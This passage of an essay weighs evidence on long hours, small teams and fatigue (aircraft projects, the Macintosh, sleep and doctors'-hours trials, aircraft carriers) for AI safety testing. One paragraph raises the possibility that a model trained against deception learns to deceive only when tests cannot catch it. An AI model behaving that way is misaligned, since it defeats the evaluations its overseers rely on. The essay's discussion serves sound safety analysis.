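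Johnson had other advantages. He took Lockheed's best people from all over the factory. The Army delivered the guns, radios and wheels within six days of his return to California, and its inspectors asked for no changes when they saw a wooden mock-up on day 19. He also had other people's work to build on. HistoryNet reports that the government gave Lockheed Bell Aircraft's documents on an earlier American jet, and that a Lockheed engineer, Nathan Price, had already designed a jet on paper. The British supplied the engine.

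The team also made a serious mistake. The Army accepted the aircraft on day 143, and that evening both air intakes collapsed during an engine run and the debris wrecked the engine. The engine's British manufacturer, de Havilland, had warned that the intakes needed to be strong, and HistoryNet says that Lockheed ignored the warning. Secrecy may have contributed, since Johnson's engineers spent most of the project designing around an engine they weren't allowed to see. The plane first flew on 8 January 1944, 54 days after the Army accepted it. Johnson had been 37 days ahead of schedule, so neglecting the warning probably lost him his whole lead.

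The better-known deaths came later, in a different version of the aircraft. The Army ordered 500 production P-80s, with a new, more powerful engine, before any plane with that engine had flown. Milo Burcham, who had made the XP-80's first flight, died in October 1944 when his engine failed on take-off. Smithsonian magazine reports that at least seven test pilots died in all, including Richard Bong, America's highest-scoring fighter ace, and blames the rush.

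HistoryNet attributes many of the early accidents to pilots who had trained on propeller planes. A jet engine could take 14 seconds to recover its thrust, which was often too long for a pilot who had slowed down too much before landing. Bong had flown the P-80 for just over four hours and forgot to switch on a fuel pump. The schedule may still be partly to blame, because a slower programme would have had more time to train people, and Lockheed later lengthened the P-80 to make a two-seat trainer. After Bong died, the Army grounded the aircraft, fully inspected five of them and flew each for 50 hours.

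The deaths happened because the Army was putting jets into production and handing them to pilots faster than anyone could learn how to fly them safely, so they provide no evidence about tired engineers. The speed also failed to achieve its military purpose. Only four P-80s reached Europe before Germany surrendered, and HistoryNet found little evidence that any flew in combat.

### Apple's Macintosh

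The team that built Apple's Macintosh computer under Steve Jobs reported longer hours and a stronger sense of mission. In *Biting the apple*, McGirt (2006) describes 90-hour weeks at "stunningly low pay" and says the programmers once debugged for 48 hours straight because they didn't want to tell Jobs they hadn't finished. One team member quoted in *Macintosh* (2014), a history of the machine, said they felt they had missed the civil-rights movement and Vietnam, but "what we had was Macintosh."

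The long hours didn't get the Macintosh out on time. O'Reilly's *T-Shirts, T-Shirts, T-Shirts* reports that the team's shirts bore a launch date of 15 May 1983, but Apple launched the computer on 24 January 1984. Jobs also lost a bet that it would reach the market before the Lisa, a larger and more expensive Apple computer, according to Apple Matters' *May 17, 1983* (2006). People often work long hours because they are late, so the missed dates don't prove that the hours were useless.

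The long hours did wear people out. The designer Jerry Manock, quoted by the auction house RR Auction, thought Burrell Smith, who designed the computer's circuits, was rapidly burning out. The team boasted of its 90-hour weeks on a sweatshirt, and at a staff party Smith taped over the nine so that it read "0 HRS/WK, And Loving It!"

Before Jobs took over, the Macintosh had an even smaller team, which achieved little. Jef Raskin started the project in 1979 and ran it for about eighteen months, rarely with more than four people. He wanted to build a cheap, simple computer for everyone, but he produced mostly writing and a crude prototype. When Jobs took charge in early 1981, he brought in star programmers, backed a better processor and used his position to protect the project from the rest of the company. A small team with a mission therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce a breakthrough.

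Jobs's small team could go fast partly because the bigger, slower Lisa team had already done much of the work. For a long time, the Macintosh programmers could write programs for their machine only on Lisa prototypes. They also used the Lisa's graphics software and the results of its extensive user tests. Steve Capps, one of the programmers, later admitted that "really we ripped off Lisa".

Jobs's engineers were committed to the project, but they didn't always do what he told them. He insisted on too little memory and an unreliable disk drive, so they quietly made sure the machine could take more memory and a different drive. When the drive failed in the Lisa, they could switch at once. As with the spare channels at Hanford, others had thought the reserve unnecessary.

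The Macintosh sold about 250,000 units in its first year, half of what Jobs had predicted, and in 1985 Apple closed three of its six factories. Sales recovered after Apple added memory and a laser printer that Jobs had tried to cancel, and an outside company wrote PageMaker, a program for laying out publications. David Bunnell, longtime publisher of Macworld magazine, called it "a cruel joke" to hold up the Macintosh as an example of how to create a great product. That is harsh, given how many later computers imitated it, but the people who rescued it were mostly fixing mistakes made by the original team or its leader.

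### OpenAI's seven-week Codex launch

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the data company Segment, later worked on the launch of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and editing software. He described the launch in July 2025, shortly after leaving OpenAI. The company had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 people in about a year while he was there, and he wrote that it had "started like Los Alamos" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

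The team went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks, Gizmodo reports, and French-Owen called it probably "the hardest I've worked in nearly a decade". According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*, they worked until 11 p.m. or midnight most nights and came in at weekends. French-Owen had never seen an organisation of any size go from an idea to a freely available product so quickly.

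This is the best of the three cases for crunch, because the team finished fast and French-Owen was proud of the result. If everyone worked twice the normal hours and lost no efficiency, crunch cut the project from 14 weeks to seven. Saving seven weeks can matter a great deal when a rival is about to release something similar.

But French-Owen had co-founded a startup, so he had presumably seen people work long hours before, yet he had never seen this pace. Something besides long hours must have made the difference. By his account, the team had about eight engineers and four researchers, many of them very experienced, and nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible compared with the cost of computing. They also had one of the world's best AI models to build on. Codex was a new product based on years of earlier research, so its launch shows how fast a good team can turn a breakthrough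 into something people can use, but it is weaker evidence about how to make a breakthrough.

French-Owen left within weeks of the launch, but the crunch may not have been the reason. He called the project one of the highlights of his career.

Money matters in Brin's case too. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, praised Brin's return to hands-on work at Google. He did so partly because Brin helped ensure that the company put enough resources into training its largest models, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike an ordinary engineer who works long hours, a founder who works 60 hours a week can also redirect a budget.

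### Why a list of successes can't settle the matter

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from successes while ignoring failures that have been forgotten. For example, people write books about the Macintosh, but few write about teams that worked 90-hour weeks on computers that sold poorly.

Suppose that 900 startups work punishing hours and 100 don't, and that 2% of each group succeed. Then 18 of the 20 successes, or 90%, will have worked punishing hours, even though the hours made no difference. Now suppose that punishing hours halve a startup's chance of success, from 2% to 1%. Nine of the 11 successes, more than four-fifths, will still have worked them.

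These numbers are invented, but they show why Graham's examples of Gates and the footballer Lionel Messi can't support the general claim. We would also need to know how many people worked just as hard and failed, and how many succeeded with less effort. Graham could reply that he only claims effort is necessary for the very best work, not that it guarantees success. A few great achievements by people who worked moderate hours would refute that weaker claim.

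The XP-80 shows that a tired team can build something good, and the details of each success story show which other advantages the team had. But to find out whether small size or pressure usually helps, researchers also need to study ordinary and failed projects.

### Team size, time pressure and slack

The best evidence for small teams comes from *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Wu and his colleagues call a work disruptive if later work cites it but not its sources, which they take to mean that it replaced what came before. If later work cites both, they count it as developing an existing idea.

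They calculated a paper's disruption as D = (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the sources, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. D ranges from −1 to 1.

Small teams produced much more disruptive work. As team size rose from one to 50, disruptiveness fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Most of the effect remained when the researchers followed the same people as they moved between smaller and larger teams, so the effect isn't just due to unusual people preferring to work alone.

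The measure has weaknesses. A paper with a long list of sources gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which lowers its score even if its ideas are original. Disruption also isn't the same as value, and Wu and his colleagues concluded that science needs large teams to develop what small ones discover. The Macintosh reversed this order, since a small team finished what larger groups had begun. Most importantly for the founders, the study didn't measure anyone's hours, so it supports small teams but not long hours.

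Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer (2002) studied pressure more directly in *Creativity Under the Gun*. They asked 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies to fill in a diary every working day, and collected more than 9,000 entries. The employees rated their time pressure from one to seven and described something that had happened at work. The researchers then searched the descriptions for signs of creative thinking, such as discovering something or coming up with an idea.

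Employees were 45% less likely to think creatively on days when they gave pressure the top rating than on other days. They also tended to be less creative for a day or two afterwards. Yet they generally felt more creative under pressure. This weakens much of the evidence from founders and their staff, who usually report how productive an intense period felt.

Some people, however, thought creatively even under great pressure, and they closely fit the founders' picture. Amabile and her colleagues described them as feeling "on a mission". They believed that the work mattered and the deadline was real, and they could spend much of the day on one task without interruption. Most people under the same pressure rushed between meetings and unrelated demands, which the researchers compared to being on a treadmill. People under little pressure could also be creative if their managers encouraged them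 to explore.

The researchers did not randomly assign employees to high-pressure or low-pressure days. A difficult day may leave little to be creative about, and busy people may write shorter diary entries that mention fewer ideas. Still, the researchers compared ordinary working days, good and bad, which no collection of success stories does. They measured pace and focus rather than hours. A lab could create the conditions for feeling "on a mission" by cancelling meetings and giving each person one important problem, without asking anyone to work late.

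In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked how much spare capacity, or slack, an organisation should have. They surveyed roughly 260 departments in the foreign subsidiaries of two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked managers how badly output would suffer if staff had to spend 10% of their time on unrelated work, and what would happen if the budget fell by 10%. A department that could easily absorb the loss counted as having a lot of slack. Nohria and Gulati then compared the answers with the value of each department's recent innovations.

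Innovation rose with slack up to a point, then fell. Nohria and Gulati argued that people need some slack to try uncertain ideas, but that too much makes them careless about which projects they continue. This partly supports Brin, who worries about people doing the minimum. But a team whose members already work until midnight is unlikely to have too much slack, so on this evidence more slack would probably make it more innovative. The study relies on managers' own estimates at a single time, and a lab can't use it to determine how much slack is best.

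### One engineer with a team of AI agents

These studies all predate AI agents that can write software for days at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it translated Bun into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days.

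That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Someone who worked for 12 hours without a break would have to read almost 70 lines a minute to see them all once. So the engineer's working hours can't have determined the speed as they would have if people had typed the code. A longer day might have helped a little, but agents, which can run around the clock, did most of the work.

GitHub, the software-hosting company, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent in much the same way. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer directed most of the work with a team's support. The new version had more than 800,000 lines, took about three and a half months, and cost around $120,000 in AI fees. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub's rewrite was about one and a half times the size of Bun's but took nearly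 ten times as long. The projects differ in many ways, but this suggests that work other than writing code, such as deciding what to build or checking that it worked, took much of the time.

These cases support the founders' view that a tiny team can do what used to take a large one, and they weaken the argument for long hours. But people may also be tempted to work more, because an engineer who goes home without making a decision can now lose a night's work by dozens of agents. If a tired engineer gives a bad instruction, the agents can also carry out the mistake on a much larger scale.

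A port also suits agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so the engineer can run both and compare them. Work toward a breakthrough usually has no old version to check against.

### Does the claim carry over to safety research?

Labs have good reason to give some of their safety research to small, independent teams. Wu and his colleagues found that small teams more often replace existing ideas than large ones do, and safety researchers still lack reliable ways to understand and control models. These teams should also be free to concentrate, since Amabile's "on a mission" exception depended on focus as much as on belief in the work. Labs can set up such teams and protect their focus without requiring 80-hour weeks.

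A small safety team still needs a large organisation around it. Johnson had the Army's help and Bell's documents, and Jobs's programmers had the Lisa. A safety team needs access to the newest models, plenty of computing power and colleagues who will put its methods into the product. If a lab gives its safety researchers urgency and team spirit but not these things, they will resemble Raskin's Macintosh team, which lacked such support, more than Jobs's.

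Safety research also gets less reliable feedback than most of the founders' examples. When the XP-80's intakes failed, there was a loud bang and the engineers knew by dawn that they had ruined the engine. If researchers train a model not to deceive people and it then passes their tests, it may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive only when the tests won't catch it. A fast team can spend months building on a result like this before anyone discovers it was wrong. Speed is more useful for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a new tool detects a fault that researchers planted in a model.

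Graham writes that the only way to find your limit is to cross it and notice that your work has become worse. A researcher may be able to do this, because when they are tired their code breaks or their ideas stop working, and they can repeat the experiment after a rest. It is bad advice for someone who tests models before release, because a tester who misses a dangerous behaviour sees the same clean result as one who checked a safe model, and so won't notice that they have crossed the limit. The employees Amabile studied couldn't judge their own creativity under pressure, even in work they had just done.

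Determined people may also find it harder to give up on a bad idea. Graham concedes this in a footnote, where he compares people who keep telling themselves to try harder with victims of Spanish flu, who are harmed by their own immune systems. In safety research, a team that has given up its weekends for a method may be the last to see that it doesn't work, so someone outside the team should help decide whether to continue.

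## What do long hours and short sleep do to judgement?

If tired testers can't tell that their work has got worse, someone else has to measure it. Researchers have done this for factory workers, hospital doctors and volunteers in sleep laboratories, but rarely for other researchers.

### Output in the munitions factories

The most detailed figures on very long working weeks come from British munitions factories in the First World War. When the war began, the government suspended its rules on hours in plants that made war supplies, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up a committee to study fatigue, and its investigators took figures on hours and output from the factories' wage records. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed those figures a century later.

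His main data are 122 weekly observations of four groups in one large factory, from 15 youths who bored caps to about 100 women who turned the bodies of fuses. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours.

On Pencavel's fitted curve, x hours of work beyond the 49th add 126x − 4.53x² units to the week's output. A 56-hour week (x = 7) therefore adds 660 units and a 70-hour week (x = 21) adds 648, so the last 14 hours produced nothing. Someone who made 126 units an hour for 49 hours, then kept working to 63 hours, would still average 112 an hour. A manager looking at that average would see a fairly productive worker, although the 63rd hour was adding almost nothing.

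Weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10% less than weeks with the same total hours and Sunday off. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven, which supports Kelly Johnson's ban on Sunday work at Lockheed.

These workers had good reasons to keep going, since the country was at war and most of them earned piece rates. Pencavel suspects that people in a national emergency may suppress tiredness that would show in peacetime. He could also measure only those who turned up, so anyone too ill to work was missing from the figures. Both effects would make long hours look better than they were.

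The data have serious gaps, though. Few of the observations are above 63 hours, so Pencavel's safer conclusion is that output hardly changed beyond 60. Nobody assigned the hours at random, so a week with unusual hours may have been unusual in other ways. Among 43 women who did the heaviest job in shell-making, output kept rising in line with hours. This doesn't contradict the main result, because none of them averaged more than 63 hours and most worked fewer than 49. Still, he concludes that the threshold varies with the person and the job.

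For research it could be higher or lower. Researchers may last longer because they don't spend the day clamping heavy shells into a lathe. But hard thinking may wear people out sooner than routine work does, as Graham's five-hour limit suggests. Hours of research also differ in value. An idea in the 65th hour might be worth more than the rest of the week's work, while a wrong conclusion might waste the following month.

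### Weak evidence on knowledge work

Lynette Bye, who coaches people trying to do as much good as they can with their careers, looked for better evidence on how long they can usefully work. In her review on the forum LessWrong, she calls the result "the blog equivalent of a null finding".

In *Deep Work*, Cal Newport makes the popular claim that even experts can manage only about four hours of intense concentration a day. Bye traced the claim to a 1993 paper on deliberate practice by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer. Elizabeth Van Nostrand had earlier checked that paper's sources and found that many were tiny studies of monotonous tasks, such as responding to patterns of light. Those studies couldn't establish a limit of four hours, or any other number.

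The only data Bye found on hours and output in office work came from 1,114 chief executives, whose assistants helped researchers reconstruct their days. They worked 52 hours a week on average, and those who worked 10% more ran companies that were 3.3% more productive. When Bye plotted hours against sales, the curve seemed to flatten shortly after 40 hours, but she judged this by eye and did not adjust for other factors. Chief executives of thriving companies may also work longer because they have more to do.

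Studies of learning are more rigorous but further from the question. In one, postmen learned to type on different schedules. Those who practised for one hour a day needed about 35 hours to learn the keyboard, and those who practised for four hours a day needed about 50. The second group still finished sooner, in 12 days instead of 35. This favours intensity if finishing early matters more than saving hours, as people with short timelines may think.

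Bye gives more weight to what productive people told her. They commonly reported doing three to five hours a day of their most demanding work, plus several hours of lighter work. She also knows people who do 8 to 12 hours of focused work a day, and most of them are chronically stressed, though she can't tell whether the work causes the stress or the reverse. She guesses that extra hours lose much of their value somewhere between 40 and 50 a week, and reduce total output somewhere between 50 and 70. She bases this guess only on the munitions studies and the chief executives, so it adds little independent support for Pencavel.

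She also thinks that choosing the right task matters more than hours. If one project is worth ten times as much as another, a person who picks well and works 40 hours will achieve far more than one who picks badly and works 80. So tiredness may do the most harm by making people choose worse tasks, an effect none of these studies measured.

### Two weeks of short nights

Long hours don't always mean short sleep. A 996 week (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) leaves 12 hours free each workday, which is enough for a full night's sleep if the commute is short. But someone who works 100 hours over seven days has less than ten hours a day for everything else, including sleep.

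*Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on moderate sleep loss, in which healthy volunteers lived in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania for 20 days. After three ordinary nights, 13 people were given four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, another 13 were given six hours, and nine were given eight. Every two hours during the day they took a set of tests, including a ten-minute attention test in which they had to respond as soon as a signal appeared. A response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

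Lapses increased over the two weeks, fastest in the four-hour group and hardly at all in the eight-hour group. To show how bad this was, the researchers compared the volunteers with others who had stayed awake for three nights running. By the end, people who had six hours in bed were lapsing about as often as someone who had missed a whole night's sleep. Those who had four hours were at the level of two missed nights. Reports of the experiment often give the two-night figure for six hours of sleep, a mistake that the scheduling-software company Soon corrects in *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*

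The volunteers mostly didn't notice their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then levelled off, while their performance kept falling. After two weeks the four-hour and six-hour groups felt about equally sleepy, although the four-hour group was doing much worse. Soldiers, founders and AI researchers who say they have got used to short nights may be describing this levelling off.

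The researchers predicted the lapses best by counting hours awake beyond a daily limit, which they estimated at about 15.8 hours. Someone who is awake for 18 hours a day exceeds the limit by 2.2 hours each day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. Someone who skips one night's sleep and stays awake for 40 hours exceeds it by about 24. The two totals are similar, which helps explain how sleeping six hours a night for two weeks can do as much damage as an all-nighter.

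That limit is an average, and people varied widely around it. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people consistently suffer much more from lost sleep than others, as if this were a fixed trait. A founder who does well on five hours may therefore be wrong to assume that their staff can too. People can't safely judge how much lost sleep affects them by how tired they feel, because feelings of tiredness stopped tracking performance in the first experiment.

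Unlike people at work, the laboratory volunteers had no coffee, no job and no reason to care about a dull test, and nearly all of them were young men. Interest in the work might keep someone more alert, and caffeine certainly would for a while. Another laboratory also found a different pattern over time. According to Soon, Belenky and colleagues (2003) gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. In the five-hour and seven-hour groups, speed fell at first, then seemed to level off instead of getting steadily worse.

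Neither of those groups had recovered after three nights of eight hours. In another experiment (*Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*), Banks and colleagues gave volunteers five nights of four hours' sleep, then one recovery night of up to ten. A longer recovery night helped people stay awake and think faster, but their attention didn't improve in the same way. A lab that starts its safety tests after a two-week sprint and one free weekend probably can't assume that the testers are rested.

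### From attention to decisions

A lapse of attention could make a tester miss the one worrying line in a long transcript. Deciding whether a model is safe to release also takes judgement, and the evidence on how long hours and short sleep affect judgement is less consistent than the evidence on attention.

Choong, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control*, pooled 24 studies of 712 healthy people. The studies tested whether people could hold back an automatic response, for example by pressing a button for every letter except X. Sleep loss worsened performance by a little under half a standard deviation, so the average sleep-deprived person did worse than about two-thirds of rested people. Most of the studies were not properly randomised. Results from one of the two tests used showed signs of publication bias, the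 tendency for journals to print positive results, but correcting for missing studies did not change the estimate for that test. Holding back an automatic response is useful to a reviewer who has approved 40 harmless items and is about to approve the 41st, but it is only a small part of making a decision.

No equally good pooled figure exists for decisions as a whole. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (2025) reviews 25 articles without combining their results. Sixteen of them found that sleep loss made decisions worse, while some experiments with economic choices found no effect. Two of the comparisons are especially relevant to crunch. In one, people took more risks after several short nights but not after a single night without sleep. In the other, several short nights weakened people's ability to combine information from different sources more than one sleepless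 night did. Anyone deciding on a release needs that ability to put many test results together.

Short sleep may impair even careful people's judgement. *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020) reports two experiments on 74 young adults, in which short sleep made people take more risks. Those who normally gathered a lot of evidence before deciding gathered less when short of sleep. Part of that drop could be chance, since anyone who was unusually thorough on one occasion is likely to be closer to average on the next.

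Some researchers have found that short sleep does little harm to complex thinking. The European Sleep Research Society's *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* reports that Wüst and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of one short night and found lower alertness, but that complex tasks may have been unaffected. They had few such studies, and the tests may also be too crude to detect a change. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) argues that people's overall scores can stay the same while the way they reach their choices gets worse. So there is good evidence that short sleep damages attention, and reasonable but mixed evidence that it damages judgement. One late night before a decision is probably much less risky than a month of late nights.

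### Trials of doctors' hours

Hospitals provide the closest test of long hours in work where a mistake can kill. Pencavel cites one study that found nurses were more likely to make errors when they worked shifts of more than 12 hours or weeks of more than 40 hours, and another that found junior doctors had more car crashes after extended shifts. Comparisons like the one among nurses can mislead, because a ward that needs a lot of overtime may also have sicker patients. Several teams have therefore assigned schedules at random.

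Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) compared two work schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. The traditional schedule had regular shifts of 24 hours or more, and the new one limited shifts to about 16 hours. Observers followed the interns, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was on rated every incident. Interns on the traditional schedule made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100 on the new one. (A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.) In a companion study, interns on the new schedule worked almost 20 fewer hours and slept nearly six more hours a week.

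Two much larger trials found no such benefit for patients. Both compared the standard American limits on trainees' shifts with flexible rules that let them stay longer. In the FIRST trial, Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes, which treated about 139,000 patients. Under flexible rules, 9.1% of patients died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% under standard ones. In iCOMPARE, Silber and colleagues (2019) did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. Mortality within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible group and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard group.

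These results are good evidence that long shifts don't cause a disaster. They don't show that long weeks are safe, because both groups in both trials had to stay within an average of 80 hours a week. Silber and colleagues also aimed only to rule out a difference of one percentage point or more in the change in death rates, which would be one extra death for every 100 patients. Smaller differences could still matter a great deal.

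The trials also differed in what they counted: Landrigan's team counted errors, whether or not they hurt anyone, while the larger trials counted deaths and complications. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of a trainee's errors before they do harm, so a tired intern could make more mistakes without more patients dying. An AI lab can't rely on this protection unless someone actually checks its testers' work.

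Handovers complicate the comparison further. When a doctor goes home earlier, a colleague who knows the patients less well has to take over and may not be told something important. In FIRST, 32% of surgical trainees under flexible rules said they had handed over a patient with an active problem, compared with 46% under standard rules. Trainees under flexible rules were also less likely to have left during an operation. Shorter shifts may have made doctors more alert but also caused more mistakes at handover, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

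In the ROSTERS trial, Landrigan and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in six children's intensive care units, each of which used both kinds of schedule at different times. This time the trainees made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, with 97 per 1,000 patient-days on shifts of 16 hours or less, compared with 79 on shifts of 24 hours or more.

Heavier workloads probably explain why the shorter shifts went with more errors. Each trainee on those shifts looked after an average of 8.8 patients, up from 6.7, because the hospitals had spread the same doctors more thinly. When the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts no longer went with more errors. The results also varied between hospitals: errors rose in three, stayed about the same in two and fell in one. The adjustment doesn't prove that workload was the cause, since nobody assigned the workloads at random.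 But the explanation fits the earlier trial in Boston, where the hospital put four interns on the new schedule to do work that three had done before.

A lab could easily repeat the ROSTERS mistake. If it sends its testers home at six but keeps the same launch date, number of tests and staff, they will have to rush each test or hand half-finished investigations to each other. Shorter hours are likely to make testing safer only if the lab also adds people, drops less important tests or postpones the launch. Handovers may be less of a problem for testers than for doctors, because a model's outputs stay on file while a patient's condition changes overnight. But a colleague who reads the file the next morning won't know which odd answers the first tester had started to worry about.

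### More catches, but more missed dangers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer checks items that each contain a fault. In a 50-hour week they check 50 items and miss 5% of the faults, so they catch 47.5 on average. In a 70-hour week they check 60 items and miss 12%, so they catch 52.8, which makes the longer week better by total faults caught.

Now suppose that ten of the items are critical, that the reviewer checks all ten in either week, and that misses are independent. The chance of catching every critical fault is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, in the 50-hour week and 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, in the 70-hour week.

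The result depends heavily on how much the miss rate rises, as the table shows. In the third row, the miss rate rises from 5% to 6.8%, based on Landrigan's Boston trial, where interns on the longer schedule made 36% more serious errors.

| Hours | Items checked | Miss rate | Average catches | Chance of catching all 10 critical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 60% |
| 70 | 60 | 5.5% | 56.7 | 57% |
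| 70 | 60 | 6.8% | 55.9 | 49% |
| 70 | 60 | 12% | 52.8 | 28% |

If the miss rate rises only to 5.5%, long hours look worthwhile, because the reviewer catches about nine more faults and the chance of catching every critical one falls by only three percentage points. In safety research, where the total caught is what counts, the longer week is better until the miss rate reaches about 21%. In safety assurance, any rise makes a missed danger more likely, and a rise to 12% more than halves the chance of catching every critical fault.

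The example favours long hours by assuming that the reviewer gets through 20% more items in 70 hours than in 50. On Pencavel's curve, munitions workers made only about 8% more. At that rate the reviewer would check 54 items, miss 12% and catch 47.5, as many as in the shorter week, so the extra 20 hours would be useless even for research.

It is also unfair to long hours because it assumes that the reviewer always gets to the critical items. Suppose there are 60 items to check before a launch, nobody knows which ten are critical, and a reviewer on a 50-hour week leaves ten items unread. That reviewer's chance of catching all the critical faults drops to about 8%, since some of them are probably among the unread items. The tired reviewer who reads everything has a 28% chance. This is the best argument for overtime in a testing team, and it is strong if the launch date can't move and there is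 nobody else to help.

If the date can move, the argument mostly no longer applies. A rested reviewer checking one item an hour needs ten more working hours to finish the pile, and their chance of catching everything returns to 60%. A second rested reviewer could do the same without any delay. If the team can tell in advance which items are most likely to be critical, it can check those first and leave the rest.

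A lab could measure its own miss rate by planting known faults among the items its testers review, without telling them which ones. It could then compare how many they find in an ordinary week with how many they find at the end of a sprint. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. The comparison would be more reliable than asking the testers whether they feel tired.

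## Can an organisation be both fast and reliable?

A team can be more reliable than any of its members. A tired tester will miss some faults, but a colleague may catch them if the team has arranged a second check. So people who favour intensity can accept the evidence on tiredness and still argue that a well-organised lab could work both fast and safely. Their best evidence comes from the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, while the best evidence against them comes from inquiries into three spacecraft that NASA lost between 1986 and 2003.

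### How carrier crews avoid accidents

By the 1980s, many researchers thought that any organisation doing complex, dangerous work at high speed would eventually have a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these disasters "normal accidents", because the potential for them lies more in the system's design than in anyone's negligence. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) presented an apparent exception, based on following two aircraft carriers, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific. Researchers now call an organisation "high-reliability" if it does hazardous work all the time but has very few serious accidents.

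Conditions on board the aircraft carrier looked dangerous. Planes took off and landed on a short, moving runway, close to live bombs and running engines. One officer described the crew as "20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an airplane close-up". About half of the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months.

The crews still made few serious mistakes. A landing plane catches a cable across the deck, and the crew has to set four machines below deck for each plane's weight. Setting a machine for too heavy a plane can tear off the plane's hook, and setting it for too light a plane can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. In April 1987 the Enterprise reached its 250,000th such landing, which meant about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced crew members thought the entire fleet had made six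 or seven errors that serious in twenty years, or roughly one per million settings.

Rochlin and colleagues attributed this partly to overlapping checks. Up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship listened while the crew called out the settings. Experienced listeners reacted almost at once when something didn't fit, even though they didn't follow every word. The four machines also had separate teams, so one team's mistake couldn't affect all four.

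Crews trained constantly. Before a deployment, they spent many weeks learning to handle single aircraft and many more working up to crowded decks. Nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another. The researchers thought the steady arrival of newcomers helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and kept the experts from becoming complacent. Louis Slotin's colleagues at Los Alamos had no such protection against complacency when they watched him perform by hand a procedure he had safely done many times before.

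Authority was also more flexible than you might expect from the Navy's ranks. People of different ranks planned the next day's flying by arguing and bargaining, and rarely needed an order from a superior to settle it. Roles shifted with the task. Officers relied heavily on long-serving petty officers, who often knew the details of a job better than the officers did, though the best-informed person didn't automatically take command.

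Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right.

The carriers also had slack that a manager looking for savings might have cut. Although space on board was tight, some units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over if another failed, and some people were "just watching" their colleagues.

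These findings are good evidence that people can work safely at a high pace, but not that they can work safely for long hours, because Rochlin and colleagues didn't report how many hours anyone worked. They also saw the Navy shorten one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, which meant the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. The crew got through the exercise, but the referees had to adapt their grading, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The researchers warned that the Navy's "can-do" officers were slow to admit that a ship wasn't ready.

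### Why an AI lab can't simply copy a carrier

Most importantly, AI labs lack long practice at a repeated task with quick feedback. A carrier crew makes 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment of six to eight months and knows within seconds whether each one worked. A lab makes far fewer major releases, each new model can behave differently from the last, and a missed fault may stay hidden. Testers therefore can't easily develop the sense of what is normal that lets a sailor notice one wrong number in a stream of chatter.

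Some safety work resembles a flight deck. People who watch for misuse of a model, or who run the same tests on every new version, repeat similar tasks every day and can practise on planted faults. A lab could probably do that work quickly with overlapping checks and regular drills. Deciding whether an unfamiliar model is safe to release is less routine, more like the first flight of a new plane.

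Stopping a model's release is also more disruptive than stopping a landing. A sailor who wrongly waves off a plane makes the pilot fly round again, while an employee who wrongly stops a release may set the company back weeks. A lab can give everyone the right to call a halt, but few will use it if they expect a false alarm to damage their careers.

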